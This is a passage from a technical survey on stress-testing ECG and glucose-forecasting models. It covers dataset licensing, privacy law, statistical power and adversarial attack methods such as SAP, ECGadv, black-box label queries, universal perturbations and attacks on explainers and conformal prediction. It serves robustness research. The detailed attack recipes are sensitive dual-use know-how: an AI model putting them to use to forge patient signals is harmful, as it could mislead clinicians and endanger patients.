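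Under controlled access, someone also reviews the request. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for one large exercise study as "onerous", with human review before researchers get temporary access, and leaves such datasets out of its forecasting benchmark. Under the *NIDDK CR DUA Cloud Use Addendum* (2026) from the NIDDK Central Repository, a US government archive of diabetes studies, approval to use certain data for a research purpose does not by itself allow a researcher to load them into the archive's own analysis workspace.

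The names for levels of dataset access, such as "controlled", are not standard, so a tester has to read each dataset's terms. Prioleau and colleagues, for example, count every dataset with a data use agreement as controlled, including OhioT1DM.

### What the terms allow

The licences on MIT-BIH, CinC 2017 and PTB-XL all allow a tester to publish altered copies that credit the source. PTB-XL's licence is CC BY 4.0, according to ECGBench's *PTB-XL* page. CC BY also requires a statement that the material has changed, which matters for a perturbed ECG because the change is not visible. A "no derivatives" licence lets a tester alter recordings in private but not share the result. For that reason, GlucoFM-Bench, a collection of open glucose data with a copy on Hugging Face, leaves out the Chilean dataset UCHTT1DM.

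Secondhand lists of licences are unreliable. The Hugging Face page lists a no-derivatives licence for UCHTT1DM and CC BY 4.0 for two Shanghai datasets, but Prioleau and colleagues found no licence attached to any of the three. If the original source lists no licence, a tester who wants to publish should ask the owners for permission, because the absence of a licence does not grant it.

AWS's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* page lists the dataset's licence as ODbL, which requires anyone who publishes an altered version of the database to release it under ODbL or a compatible licence. They must also offer the whole altered database, a file of the alterations, or a description of the method used to make them. Releasing the perturbations with the attack code would satisfy this second requirement. Two of the glucose datasets in GlucoFM-Bench, CGMacros and D1NAMO, also have "share alike" licences, but only the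 CGMacros licence forbids commercial use. A tester therefore cannot merge altered copies of the two into one dataset that complies with both licences, but could release them as separate files.

**Sending data to an outside AI service.** A black-box test of a commercial model means sending the vendor many altered copies of the same patient's signal. The CC BY, ODC-By and ODbL licences don't prevent this, but PhysioNet's agreements for credentialed and restricted data make users promise that they "will not share access" with anyone else. PhysioNet's 2023 guidance applied this to language models used through a company's API. VitalDB's terms forbid disclosure to anyone outside the user's organisation without the provider's consent, which would include disclosure to an AI company. A tester with data under such terms can attack a model that runs on their own computers. They can also train a substitute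 model there and attack the commercial model with examples from an open dataset.

Researchers who mix sources have to treat each one separately. *Shape and amplitude decoupling* published its processed version of an ODbL waveform database, withheld the VitalDB signals, and supplied a small synthetic dataset so that others could run the code. PhysioNet can host datasets derived from credentialed records and require the same course and agreement as for the original, as it does for the clinical decision-making study.

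### A worked case: publishing perturbed OhioT1DM traces

Suppose a researcher has attacked a glucose forecaster by altering OhioT1DM readings by up to 15 mg/dL and wants to post the altered traces online.

The participants' consent is the first obstacle to a public download. Marling reports that the 12 people agreed to have their de-identified data shared with outside researchers, and that the consent form specified which types of data could be shared and with whom. A public download would also make the data available to people who are not researchers.

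The contract is less clear, because the access procedure has changed twice. In 2020, legal signatories of Ohio University and the researcher's institution both had to sign a data use agreement. In May 2024 the university took down the server over security problems, and researchers then had to email a signed form. Researchers now submit their name, job title and institution as described on the SmartHealth lab's *OhioT1DM Dataset* page, and the lab says it will send an encrypted copy within about a week. The page does not mention an agreement, although the lab's earlier notice did. Anyone who signed the old agreement is presumably still bound by it. New users should ask for the terms in writing, because the participants' original consent still applies.

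The researcher has only a weak argument that the altered traces are new data. If the true reading is 112 mg/dL and the published one is 127, every reader knows the true value to within 15 mg/dL, and the meals and insulin doses are unchanged. If the researcher also publishes the perturbation, a reader can subtract it to recover the original exactly.

Wolff, Aiello and colleagues (2026) combined many glucose datasets in *MetaboNet*. They state that they have no right to redistribute OhioT1DM, so they publish a script that converts a researcher's own copy to the common format. They redistribute REPLACE-BG with the Jaeb Center's formal approval.

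The researcher should similarly publish the attack code, with instructions that let someone with a lawful copy of the data recreate the altered traces. Adding a file of only the perturbations would make the results easier to reproduce. With FGSM, the file would contain only values such as +15 and −15, and position numbers could replace the timestamps. The university might still regard the file as derived data, so the researcher should ask before posting it. The simplest way to publish complete traces is to repeat the attack on openly licensed data. Four such datasets in MetaboNet (AZT1D, BrisT1D, HUPA-UCM and T1D-UOM) are licensed under CC BY 4.0 and together include data from 78 people, which is also a better sample than 12.

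Some compilers may already have become more careful about redistribution. Cinar and Maleshkova originally combined 15 datasets with 2,510 people in *DiaData*, but version 3 (2026) has 13 datasets and 1,720 people. The two missing datasets, DiaTrend and T1DiabetesGranada, account for the entire drop of 790 people, and both are under controlled access. The release does not explain the change, but redistribution rights are an obvious possibility.

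### What a dozen patients can show

A fair test of how a model performs on new patients requires each person's data to be entirely in either the training set or the test set. Holding out a fifth of the patients means testing on two or three people from OhioT1DM and about nine from MIT-BIH.

Suppose an attack fails on all $n$ test patients. If a fraction $p$ of the wider population were vulnerable, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on the share of vulnerable patients that the result leaves plausible:

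$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three patients the limit is 63 percent, and for nine it is 28 percent. For a tenth of PTB-XL's patients, about 1,900 people, it would be 0.16 percent. These figures hold only if the test patients are a random sample of the population, and the MIT-BIH patients are not.

Longer recordings hardly help. OhioT1DM contains 166,533 glucose readings, but readings from one person resemble each other. If each of $n$ patients supplies $m$ test windows, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two windows from the same patient, the windows carry as much information as this many independent ones:

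$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If three patients each contribute 2,000 windows, and windows from the same patient have a correlation of 0.05, the 6,000 windows carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. Doubling the number of patients would double that figure, but doubling the length of the recordings would barely change it. A margin of error calculated as if all 6,000 windows were independent will therefore be far too narrow.

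The standard OhioT1DM files split each person's data by time, with earlier readings for training and later ones for testing. This avoids the shortage of test patients because all 12 people contribute test data, but the model has already trained on data from each of them. The split suits a forecaster that will adapt to its user, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs on new patients.

Jeffries and colleagues measured both situations with separate groups of new and known patients. Forecasts were slightly more accurate for the known patients. But an untrained rule that just repeats the last reading was also slightly more accurate for them, which suggests that they had steadier glucose. The models were not built to use a patient's earlier data, so the result is only weak evidence that the split makes no difference. It also concerns clean accuracy, and the gap could be larger under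 attack.

Splitting ECG data by heartbeat is risky because a random split of MIT-BIH's roughly 110,000 labelled beats puts beats from the same person, recorded minutes apart, in both the training and test sets. Even a split by recording needs care, because records 201 and 202 come from the same person, and Moody and Mark advise keeping them together. The dataset also covers only 47 people, so a rare arrhythmia may occur in so few of them that the test set has no examples or the training set has almost none.

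Cinar and Maleshkova note that most glucose studies train on fewer than 20 people, and that deep learning models for classifying hypoglycemia tend to overfit when trained on small datasets. A successful attack on such a model may be weak evidence that a commercial forecaster trained on thousands of users is vulnerable.

The choice of dataset can also change how hard the test is. In BIG IDEAs, whose participants have prediabetes or no diabetes, 97.6 percent of readings lie between 70 and 180 mg/dL, according to Prioleau and colleagues, compared with 51 percent in DiaTrend. BIG IDEAs therefore offers few opportunities to test an attack meant to hide an approaching low. Across the original DiaData collection, only 4 percent of readings were in the hypoglycemic range, so a small test set may contain only a few separate episodes.

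Combining datasets gives researchers more patients, and MetaboNet's public part now has 1,895. However, people sometimes donate the same data twice. Wolff and colleagues found and removed 788 duplicated days from five patients, but each of these patients may still have data under several ID numbers, so a split by ID can put the same person in both the training and test sets. Five patients in 1,895 will barely affect an average, but the same mistake would matter a great deal in a test set of three.

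### US hospital data: choosing a de-identification method

A dataset's licence covers copying, and the owner cannot use it to waive patients' privacy rights. Privacy law matters most to people who collect new signals or publish altered ones.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds most health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. A hospital can release ECGs without each patient's authorisation if it de-identifies them in one of two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers, small geographic areas and all dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very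 small and documents why.

OhioT1DM and MIMIC-IV-ECG both used Safe Harbor, which is cheaper and easier to check than Expert Determination. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes biometric identifiers, such as finger and voice prints, and any other unique identifying characteristic, but it does not mention ECGs or glucose traces. Researchers have shown that both kinds of signal can help identify people. Expert Determination is therefore more defensible for long recordings, because the expert has to consider the signal itself.

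Removing dates also limits what researchers can study. Marling moved each OhioT1DM participant's dates by a random amount but kept the day of the week and time of day. A forecaster can still learn weekend habits, but nobody can study holidays or seasons. If a test needs real dates, HIPAA allows a "limited data set" that keeps them, but only for purposes such as research and under a data use agreement, so the data cannot be offered as an open download.

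HIPAA usually does not cover readings that people download from their own devices and donate to a project. Other federal and state laws may cover them, and any promises in the consent form also apply.

### European data: personal or anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the means of linking the two, but not anonymous data. Health data get extra protection, so a tester who holds ECGs that count as personal data needs both a general legal basis and a specific ground such as explicit consent or a research exemption. Sending them to an outside AI service also requires a suitable contract and, if the data leave the EU, a lawful basis for the transfer.

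In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered whether coded data are personal for everyone who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the agency had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

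The court held that pseudonymised data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The agency itself could identify the people who had commented, so the data were personal for the agency, and it had to tell those people about likely recipients when it collected their comments. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

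Under the ruling, a hospital that sends coded ECG recordings to a robustness laboratory must still tell patients about the laboratory. The laboratory may fall outside the GDPR if it has no key and no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling is much less helpful to someone who posts the recordings online, because some recipients may hold another recording from the same patient.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This goes further than the ruling and matters for anyone releasing a dataset. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The Commission's proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. A laboratory should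 plan around the court's test unless the new definition becomes law.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation will give testers another source of signals. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main rules on reusing health data for research only apply from 26 March 2029. From then, researchers and companies can apply to a national health data access body for a permit to use health data, which can include records from medical devices. Permitted uses include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices.

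Permit holders will work inside a secure computing environment. They may take out only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics, and may not try to identify anyone. A tester could therefore measure robust accuracy on a very large population and export the score. Publishing adversarial ECGs would be harder, because each one is a slightly altered recording of a patient and could leave only if it counted as anonymous. Black-box attacks on an outside service would also be impractical, because every query would send a patient's signal outside the environment.

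### Sending American data abroad

A US Department of Justice rule, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts who may receive large sets of sensitive American data. It covers health data on more than 10,000 US persons, counted over 12 months. De-identified, coded and encrypted data all count, so the rule still applies to data that meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. It generally bans selling or licensing such data to "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, or to people and companies linked to those countries. Vendor, employment and investment agreements with these parties are allowed only under set security requirements. An American company with ECGs from 50,000 US persons could not license them to a Chinese laboratory, and it would have to meet the security requirements to hire a Chinese contractor to label adversarial examples. If the company licenses the data to a buyer in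 another foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern.

Most academic testers will not reach these limits. The Glucose-ML collection has 2,559 people, some of them outside the United States. MIMIC-IV-ECG is far above the threshold, but the rule excludes data that are lawfully available to the public in unrestricted, open-access repositories. The limits mainly affect companies and hospitals with large private collections, which are also best placed to test a model on enough patients.

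## Generating adversarial ECGs

Plain PGD leaves visible marks on an ECG. Each step moves every sample up or down by the same amount, so a sample whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit and stays there. Han and colleagues ran 20 steps of size 1 with a limit of 10, so such a sample reached +10 or −10 after ten steps. The perturbation therefore becomes a series of flat stretches with jumps of up to 20 between neighbouring samples. On the trace these look like small square waves, which a heart does not produce, and clinicians could usually pick them out.

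The same perturbation is much harder to see in a photograph, where it only slightly changes the shade of each pixel. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) plot two lists of numbers both as grey-scale strips and as curves, and the difference between the lists is far more obvious in the curves.

### Smoothing inside the attack

One possible fix is to run PGD and then smooth the perturbation, replacing each sample with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This can destroy the attack because smoothing can cancel values that alternate in sign. With weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the centre value of +10, −10, +10 becomes $0.25 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 10 = 0$, while the centre value of +10, +10, +10 stays at +10.

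Suppose a model's score rises by 3 for each unit added to an odd-numbered sample and falls by 1 for each unit added to an even-numbered one. PGD adds 10 to each odd sample and subtracts 10 from each even one, which raises the score by 30 + 10 = 40 per pair. Smoothing then reduces the perturbation to zero except at the two ends, and the gain disappears. An attacker who plans for the smoothing would add 10 to every sample instead. Smoothing leaves that perturbation unchanged, and each pair raises the score by 30 − 10 = 20.

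The smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) of Han and colleagues finds such perturbations automatically. The attack adjusts a list of numbers $\theta$, as long as the signal, and adds a smoothed version of it to the clean ECG:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \bar{K} \circledast \theta, \qquad \bar{K} = \frac{K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + K_4 + K_5}{5}$$

The symbol $\circledast$ stands for convolution, the sliding weighted average described above. Each of $K_1$ to $K_5$ is a Gaussian kernel, a list of weights that add up to 1 and fall away from the centre in proportion to $\exp(-j^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $j$ is the distance in samples. The kernels have sizes of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and $\sigma$ of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and $\bar{K}$ is their average when they are lined up at the centre. The recordings have 300 samples a second, so the widest kernel covers about 60 milliseconds. PGD then runs on $\theta$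 instead of on the signal:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\theta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta L(f(x_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{t})), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Because the kernels are symmetric, the chain rule makes the gradient for $\theta$ equal to the ordinary gradient smoothed with the same kernels:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \bar{K} \circledast \nabla_x L$$

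In the toy case, the smoothed gradient is $-0.25 + 1.5 - 0.25 = 1$ at the odd samples and $0.75 - 0.5 + 0.75 = 1$ at the even ones. It is positive everywhere, so the attack finds the run of +10. Clipping $\theta$ also keeps the final perturbation within the budget, since a weighted average of values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ stays in that range.

Han and colleagues started $\theta$ from the result of the 20 plain PGD steps and ran 40 more, with $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. Their 2019 preprint gives no unit for $\varepsilon$. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) give the limit as 10 microvolts (µV), or 0.01 mV, citing the 2020 *Nature Medicine* version. That is a tenth of the height of a small P wave.

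Han and colleagues attacked a network from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge that had a clean accuracy of 88 percent. For atrial fibrillation, the attack succeeded only if the network changed its label to "normal", while for the other classes any wrong label counted. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of correctly classified ECGs, which implies a robust accuracy of roughly 23 percent. In the two examples illustrated in the paper, the network gave the wrong label with 100 percent confidence, so checking its confidence would not have revealed the errors.

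The other 26 percent of recordings may still be vulnerable to an attack with a different starting point or more steps. The preprint gives no success rate for plain PGD, so it is unclear how much the smoothing reduced the attack's effectiveness. Researchers still use SAP. For example, Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, test a defence against it on PTB-XL.

### Are these examples isolated?

A little noise in the equipment would undo an attack that worked only with exact sample values. Han and colleagues tested for this weakness in three ways. First, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the perturbation of one adversarial ECG, smoothed the result and clipped it to the budget. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified all 1,000 signals. Across the test set, the procedure could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6 percent of the recordings on which the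 original attack had worked.

The 1,000 signals form a band around the original trace. Where two of them crossed, the researchers joined the left part of one to the right part of the other, and the network misclassified these hybrids too. They also picked a random value within the band at each time step and smoothed the result. They made 1,000 new signals this way, and all of them were also adversarial.

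These tests explored a smaller region than they might appear to, because of the smoothing. The five kernels above reduce the noise's standard deviation from 5 to about 1.5, which is 15 percent of the budget. Smoothing also pulls random values from the band towards its middle. The tests are therefore good evidence only that the attack tolerates small errors in the perturbation.

### Replacing the fixed budget: ECGadv

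A limit on each sample treats a jagged perturbation and a smooth one of the same height as equally noticeable. Chen and colleagues instead measure how unevenly the perturbation $\delta$ changes from one sample to the next:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{Var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

The variance of the differences between neighboring values in a perturbation is about 356 for the values +10, −10, +10, −10 and zero for four values of +10. The sum of squares, a more common measure of distance, is 400 for both. Chen and colleagues write that only a constant shift has zero variance by this measure, but a perturbation that rises at a constant rate does too. On an ECG, such a rise would resemble the baseline drift that a loose electrode can cause.

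There is no fixed budget in the basic ECGadv attack. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$d(\delta) + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq k} Z_i - Z_k,\ 0\Big)$$

where $k$ is the label the attacker wants, $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls to zero once label $k$ has the highest score, and from then on the search only makes the perturbation less noticeable.

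Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer network trained on the same PhysioNet data, trying to make it misclassify traces from each of the four classes as each of the others. With the smoothness measure, the success rate was at least 99.7 percent for every pair of classes. With the sum of squares, it ranged from 95 to 100 percent, but the altered traces had rows of small peaks. They also tried soft dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves, allowing for stretches in time. It took about 12 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness measure, and left suspicious spikes.

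ECGadv's success rate of nearly 100 percent does not show that it is a stronger attack than SAP, because the two were tested on different networks and an attack with no limit on the size of its perturbation will almost always succeed. The size of the perturbation is then the more useful result, but Chen and colleagues don't report it in millivolts.

Another way to keep altered signals realistic is to use "on-manifold" perturbations, which stay close to the set of plausible ECGs. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) applies them only to recordings near the boundary between two labels. That makes sense for producing training data, but a success rate measured only on these recordings would overstate how vulnerable the model is in general.

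### Unknown timing

SAP and the basic ECGadv attack both assume that the attacker has the finished recording. Chen and colleagues designed a second version of ECGadv for an attacker who adds a perturbation while the device is still recording. At each optimization step, the attack shifts the perturbation in time by several random amounts and follows the average gradient, so it tends not to produce a perturbation that works only when it lands on a P wave. Because the device's filters may remove part of the perturbation, the attack also removes the perturbation's frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz, the mains frequencies, before adding it to the ECG.

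This version sets both a minimum and a maximum size for the perturbation. A larger perturbation is more likely to work at any timing and on other patients' recordings. Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation from a single ECG, then added it to 100 randomly chosen ECGs of the same original class, at 200 random shifts. The average success rate was 99.64 percent, and it barely changed when they used a different filter from the one in the search.

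These perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds. Shorter ones, down to 5 seconds, usually worked much less often. The success rate fell least when the target label was "other rhythm", a broad class that covers many kinds of signal. It also fell more slowly for atrial fibrillation, possibly because the network gives the whole recording that label if any part of it looks like atrial fibrillation.

All of this was done in software. When Ono and colleagues injected their perturbations through a wire, most of the effect seen in simulation disappeared, so the 99.64 percent is better treated as an upper limit for a physical attack.

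### Attacks that see only the label

A black-box attacker can estimate the direction of the gradient by sending altered signals and watching the label change. For example, the three-sample model from the first section computes the score $z = -8x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 - 1.4$ and predicts "atrial fibrillation" when $z$ is above zero. At the point $(0.05,\ 1.00,\ 0.20)$, the score is exactly zero. Raising the first sample by 0.01 mV gives "normal", while raising either of the others by the same amount gives "atrial fibrillation". These three queries give the attacker the signs of the weights, $(-,+,+)$, which are all the gradient information that FGSM uses.

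Testing samples one at a time would take 9,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for a 30-second recording. The HopSkipJump algorithm needs fewer. It starts from a signal that already has the wrong label, such as another patient's ECG, and moves it towards the original recording until it reaches the decision boundary, where the label is about to change. There it queries the model with copies of the signal, each with small random changes to all its samples. The changes that keep the wrong label point, on average, away from the boundary, so averaging them gives a direction for the next step. After that step, the algorithm returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original recording and repeats the process.

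*Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* applies this approach to a deep network that classifies heart rhythms. Random changes to every sample tend to produce a jagged perturbation, as plain PGD does. An attacker could probably make it less jagged by smoothing the random changes before sending them, which would also leave fewer directions to search. The number of queries matters more in practice. A hospital's own server might accept thousands of nearly identical recordings, but a commercial service that charges for each one or limits their number would make the attack slow and expensive.

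### One perturbation for every patient

A universal perturbation is a single waveform that an attacker can add to any recording. To compute one, the attacker needs the model and a collection of ECGs, but doesn't need to see the victim's ECG in advance. It maximises the average loss over the whole collection:

$$\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+v),\,y)\big]$$

According to Jia and Liao, hearts differ too much for a single perturbation of 10 µV to work effectively across recordings. Their attack, SCAR, allows the perturbation $v$ to reach 0.1 mV in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and 0.2 mV in leads V2 to V6. At each step, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$, removes frequencies above 15 Hz, smooths the result over about 50 milliseconds, and moves $v$ in that direction. SCAR smooths the gradient on the same principle as SAP, but it carries $v$ over from one recording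 to the next instead of starting again each time.

For comparison, Jia and Liao computed a universal perturbation with an older algorithm, DeepFool, then filtered and smoothed it. Both perturbations had the same size limits. The figures below are the percentages of recordings on which each attack succeeded.

| Recordings and model | DeepFool, smoothed afterwards | SCAR, smoothed during the search |
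|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, the convolutional network used to compute the perturbation | 80.27 | 82.46 |
| PTB-XL, a deeper residual network | 16.60 | 58.09 |
| PTB-XL, a hybrid of convolutional layers and a transformer | 34.78 | 30.95 |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.26 | 29.20 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.12 | 35.38 |

Smoothing afterwards worked almost as well as smoothing during the search on the network used to compute the perturbation, so it does not always cancel the perturbation completely, as it did in the toy case. An average over thousands of patients may contain few rapid alternations, and the budget here was 10 to 20 times larger than SAP's. SCAR has a clear advantage on the residual network, but the two methods also use different search algorithms, so smoothing may not fully explain it. The paper's table gives a success rate of 82.46 percent at the 0.2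 mV setting, while its analysis of different size limits puts the rate above 90 percent at the same setting.

SCAR's perturbation is meant to be visible. Jia and Liao argue that doctors dismiss fine jitter as a technical fault, whereas a change that looks like disease could mislead both the doctor and the model. Although the attack had no target label, 90.2 percent of its successes were misclassified as myocardial infarction (heart attack). Jia and Liao attribute this to false elevation of the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. ST elevation is a classic sign of a heart attack.

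This makes it doubtful that SCAR produces adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Cardiologists generally treat the ST segment as raised from about 0.1 mV in most leads, so a forgery within the limits could change the correct reading of the trace. A more robust model should then give the same answer as the attacked one, so the sensible response would be to check where the recording came from.

The explanation itself may also be wrong, because the waveform is the same for every recording, but hearts beat at different rates and a ten-second recording can begin anywhere in the heartbeat. Unless the recordings were aligned, which Jia and Liao do not describe, one waveform cannot raise the ST segment after every beat in every patient. The network may instead have learned to associate slow bumps of this size with heart attacks wherever they fall. That would be a weakness in the model, and a tester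 could check for it by shifting the waveform in time and seeing whether the label stays the same.

Jia and Liao report that lowering the frequency limit from 15 to 5 Hz makes the altered ECGs visually indistinguishable from the originals. They do not give a success rate for the 5 Hz limit, though it would be a more informative test of the model than the 15 Hz limit.

### Which frequencies matter

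Smooth attacks can succeed only if the model reacts to slow changes in the signal. In a 2026 University of Texas at Arlington thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari tested this on MIT-BIH with FGSM, PGD and attacks limited to particular frequency bands. Perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz reduced classification performance most steeply. Protecting the 5–20 Hz band, which carries much of the QRS complex, also made the ECG models significantly more robust, so slow changes are not the only weakness.

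This helps explain why smoothing weakens SAP only slightly. The average of its five kernels keeps about 94 percent of the amplitude of a 5 Hz wave, 41 percent at 20 Hz and 11 percent at 50 Hz. The attack can therefore use almost its full budget in the band where Tiwari found models most vulnerable.

Smoothness also limits how well filtering can remove a perturbation. ECG recorders remove very slow drift, but a filter that removed everything below 5 Hz would also remove much of the P and T waves. Testing only whether a low-pass filter stops jagged perturbations leaves out the smooth ones, which are more dangerous.

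Fast changes can still fool a classifier if the budget is large enough. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on MIT-BIH heartbeats, each of which had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. SFAttack, which is designed to hide its changes in high frequencies, succeeded 94.1 percent of the time and PGD 94.6 percent. The budget was 10 percent of each signal's range, which for a heartbeat spanning 1.5 mV is 0.15 mV per sample, 15 times the limit attributed to Han and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also tuned SFAttack's frequency cutoff, which may have loosened its restriction to high frequencies.

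Tiwari found that rare classes were also disproportionately vulnerable. An average attack success rate mostly reflects the common classes, so it can understate the risk for the arrhythmias that a model has seen least often in training. Success rates for each class would show the difference.

### Attacks on explanations and label sets

Some ECG systems include an explainer, which highlights the parts of the signal that contributed most to the label. If a model reports a conduction block and the explainer highlights the QRS complex, a doctor may take that as confirmation. Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can change the label while keeping the explanation plausible. Their attack, TSEF, solves

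$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ d\big(H(\tilde{x}),\,A'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = y',\ \ \lVert \tilde{x} - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered signal, $H$ is the explainer, $A'$ is the explanation the attacker wants, $d$ is the difference between the two explanations and $y'$ is the wrong label. The attacker must know the internals of both the classifier and the explainer.

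An attack like FGSM is poorly suited to this because it changes every sample. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total importance the explainer gives to samples outside the desired region then grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon$ times the number of those samples. Each sample may gain very little, but together they blur the explanation. TSEF therefore alternates between two stages. It first finds a short stretch of the signal that strongly affects both the label and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens individual frequencies within that stretch and keeps the result within the budget.

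The ECG test used one-second windows around heartbeats labelled as normal, left bundle branch block or right bundle branch block, with the QRS complex as the desired explanation. TSEF produced the chosen wrong label 95.1 percent of the time against an explainer called TimeX++. The explanation scored 0.713 for agreement with the QRS complex, compared with 0.639 for PGD. A score of 1 would mean that every QRS sample ranked above every other sample.

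The gain over PGD is less impressive than it looks, because PGD damaged the explanation no more than random noise did. Random noise left the explanation with a score of 0.636 and rarely changed the label, while PGD changed the label 94.6 percent of the time. For these ECGs, a plausible explanation was therefore already poor evidence of a correct label, even under an attack that ignored the explainer. On one of the synthetic datasets, PGD did damage the explanation, with a score of 0.258 compared with 0.786 for random noise and 0.845 for TSEF.

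The medical task may partly explain this. Doctors look at the shape of the QRS complex both to diagnose bundle branch block and to rule it out. An explanation that highlights the QRS complex is equally plausible for either label, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

Another safeguard is conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Adaptive versions adjust the set as confirmed diagnoses come in, typically widening it after it misses the correct label and narrowing it after a run of successes. *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on this process that changes only the order in which cases reach the monitor, within a limit on how far each case can move. For example, an attacker could put easy cases first to narrow the set just before a difficult patient, so that it leaves out the correct diagnosis.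 Because the ECGs themselves are unchanged, a test based on PGD or SAP would miss this attack.

### Foundation models and language models

An ECG foundation model learns general features from a large set of recordings, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. *FOUND-AF* (2026) lists several public ones, including HuBERT-ECG, ST-MEM, ECG-JEPA and ECGFounder. If a hospital added its own final layer to one of these and kept the result private, an attacker would still know most of the network.

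*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) demonstrates the danger on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker has a public foundation model and a small set of labelled recordings for the same task, but cannot send anything to the private models. Adversarial examples made with these resources transferred to the private models, whether developers had trained only a new final layer or retrained the whole network. They worked consistently better than examples made to disturb the public model's internal features without regard to the task.

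No equivalent attack on an ECG foundation model appears to have been published by December 2026, though the method does not seem specific to brain signals. In tests on synthetic signals, Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier built on TimesFM 2.5, a general foundation model for time series, and obtained the label they chose in 79 to more than 99 percent of cases. Anyone testing an ECG classifier built on a public foundation model should therefore include an attacker who has that model, even if the finished classifier is secret.

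Models that write a report or answer questions about an ECG have been tested even less. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) includes an "adversarial assessment", but it swaps words for their opposites, such as "wide" for "narrow", and leaves the signal unchanged. There seems to be no published attack that perturbs the ECG itself to mislead such a model. SAP should work in principle, because gradients can pass through the part of the model that reads the signal, but the tester would have to decide which changes to a written report count as errors.

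Many of these models are also unreliable without an attack. *ECG-R1* (2026) evaluated commercial, open and medical models and found that severe hallucinations were widespread. If a model hallucinates findings on clean recordings, the perturbation may not be the cause of an error on a perturbed one. A tester would first need to run the model several times on the unaltered ECG to see how much its reports vary.

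## Generating adversarial glucose traces

The smoothing that disguises an attack on an ECG would make an attack on a glucose trace ineffective. SAP keeps only 11 percent of a perturbation that repeats every six samples. In an ECG recorded at 300 samples a second, this removes most of the 50 Hz jitter. In glucose readings taken every five minutes, it would remove most of the half-hour rises and falls, which are the changes most likely to mislead a model that extends recent trends. A two-hour trace also has only 24 readings, so an attack has to target the few that most affect the model's prediction.

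A single glucose reading can be enough to act on, unlike an ECG sample, which means little without the samples around it. At 65 mg/dL a person should usually eat some sugar, and at 75 they may not need to. A tester therefore has to check the value of each altered reading as well as the size of the change.

Most forecasting models also use other data, such as insulin doses, meals and heart rate. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, point out that attacks designed for images assume continuous, numerical inputs that do not depend on one another. Glucose data do depend on one another. If false readings climb steeply after a large insulin dose with no meal in the log, each reading may be possible but the combination is odd. In OhioT1DM, a false reading of 185 might appear alongside a fingerstick test of 95.

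### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the recent glucose readings, $u$ the other data, $f$ the forecaster and $\delta_i$ the change to reading $i$. An attacker who wants a falsely high forecast solves

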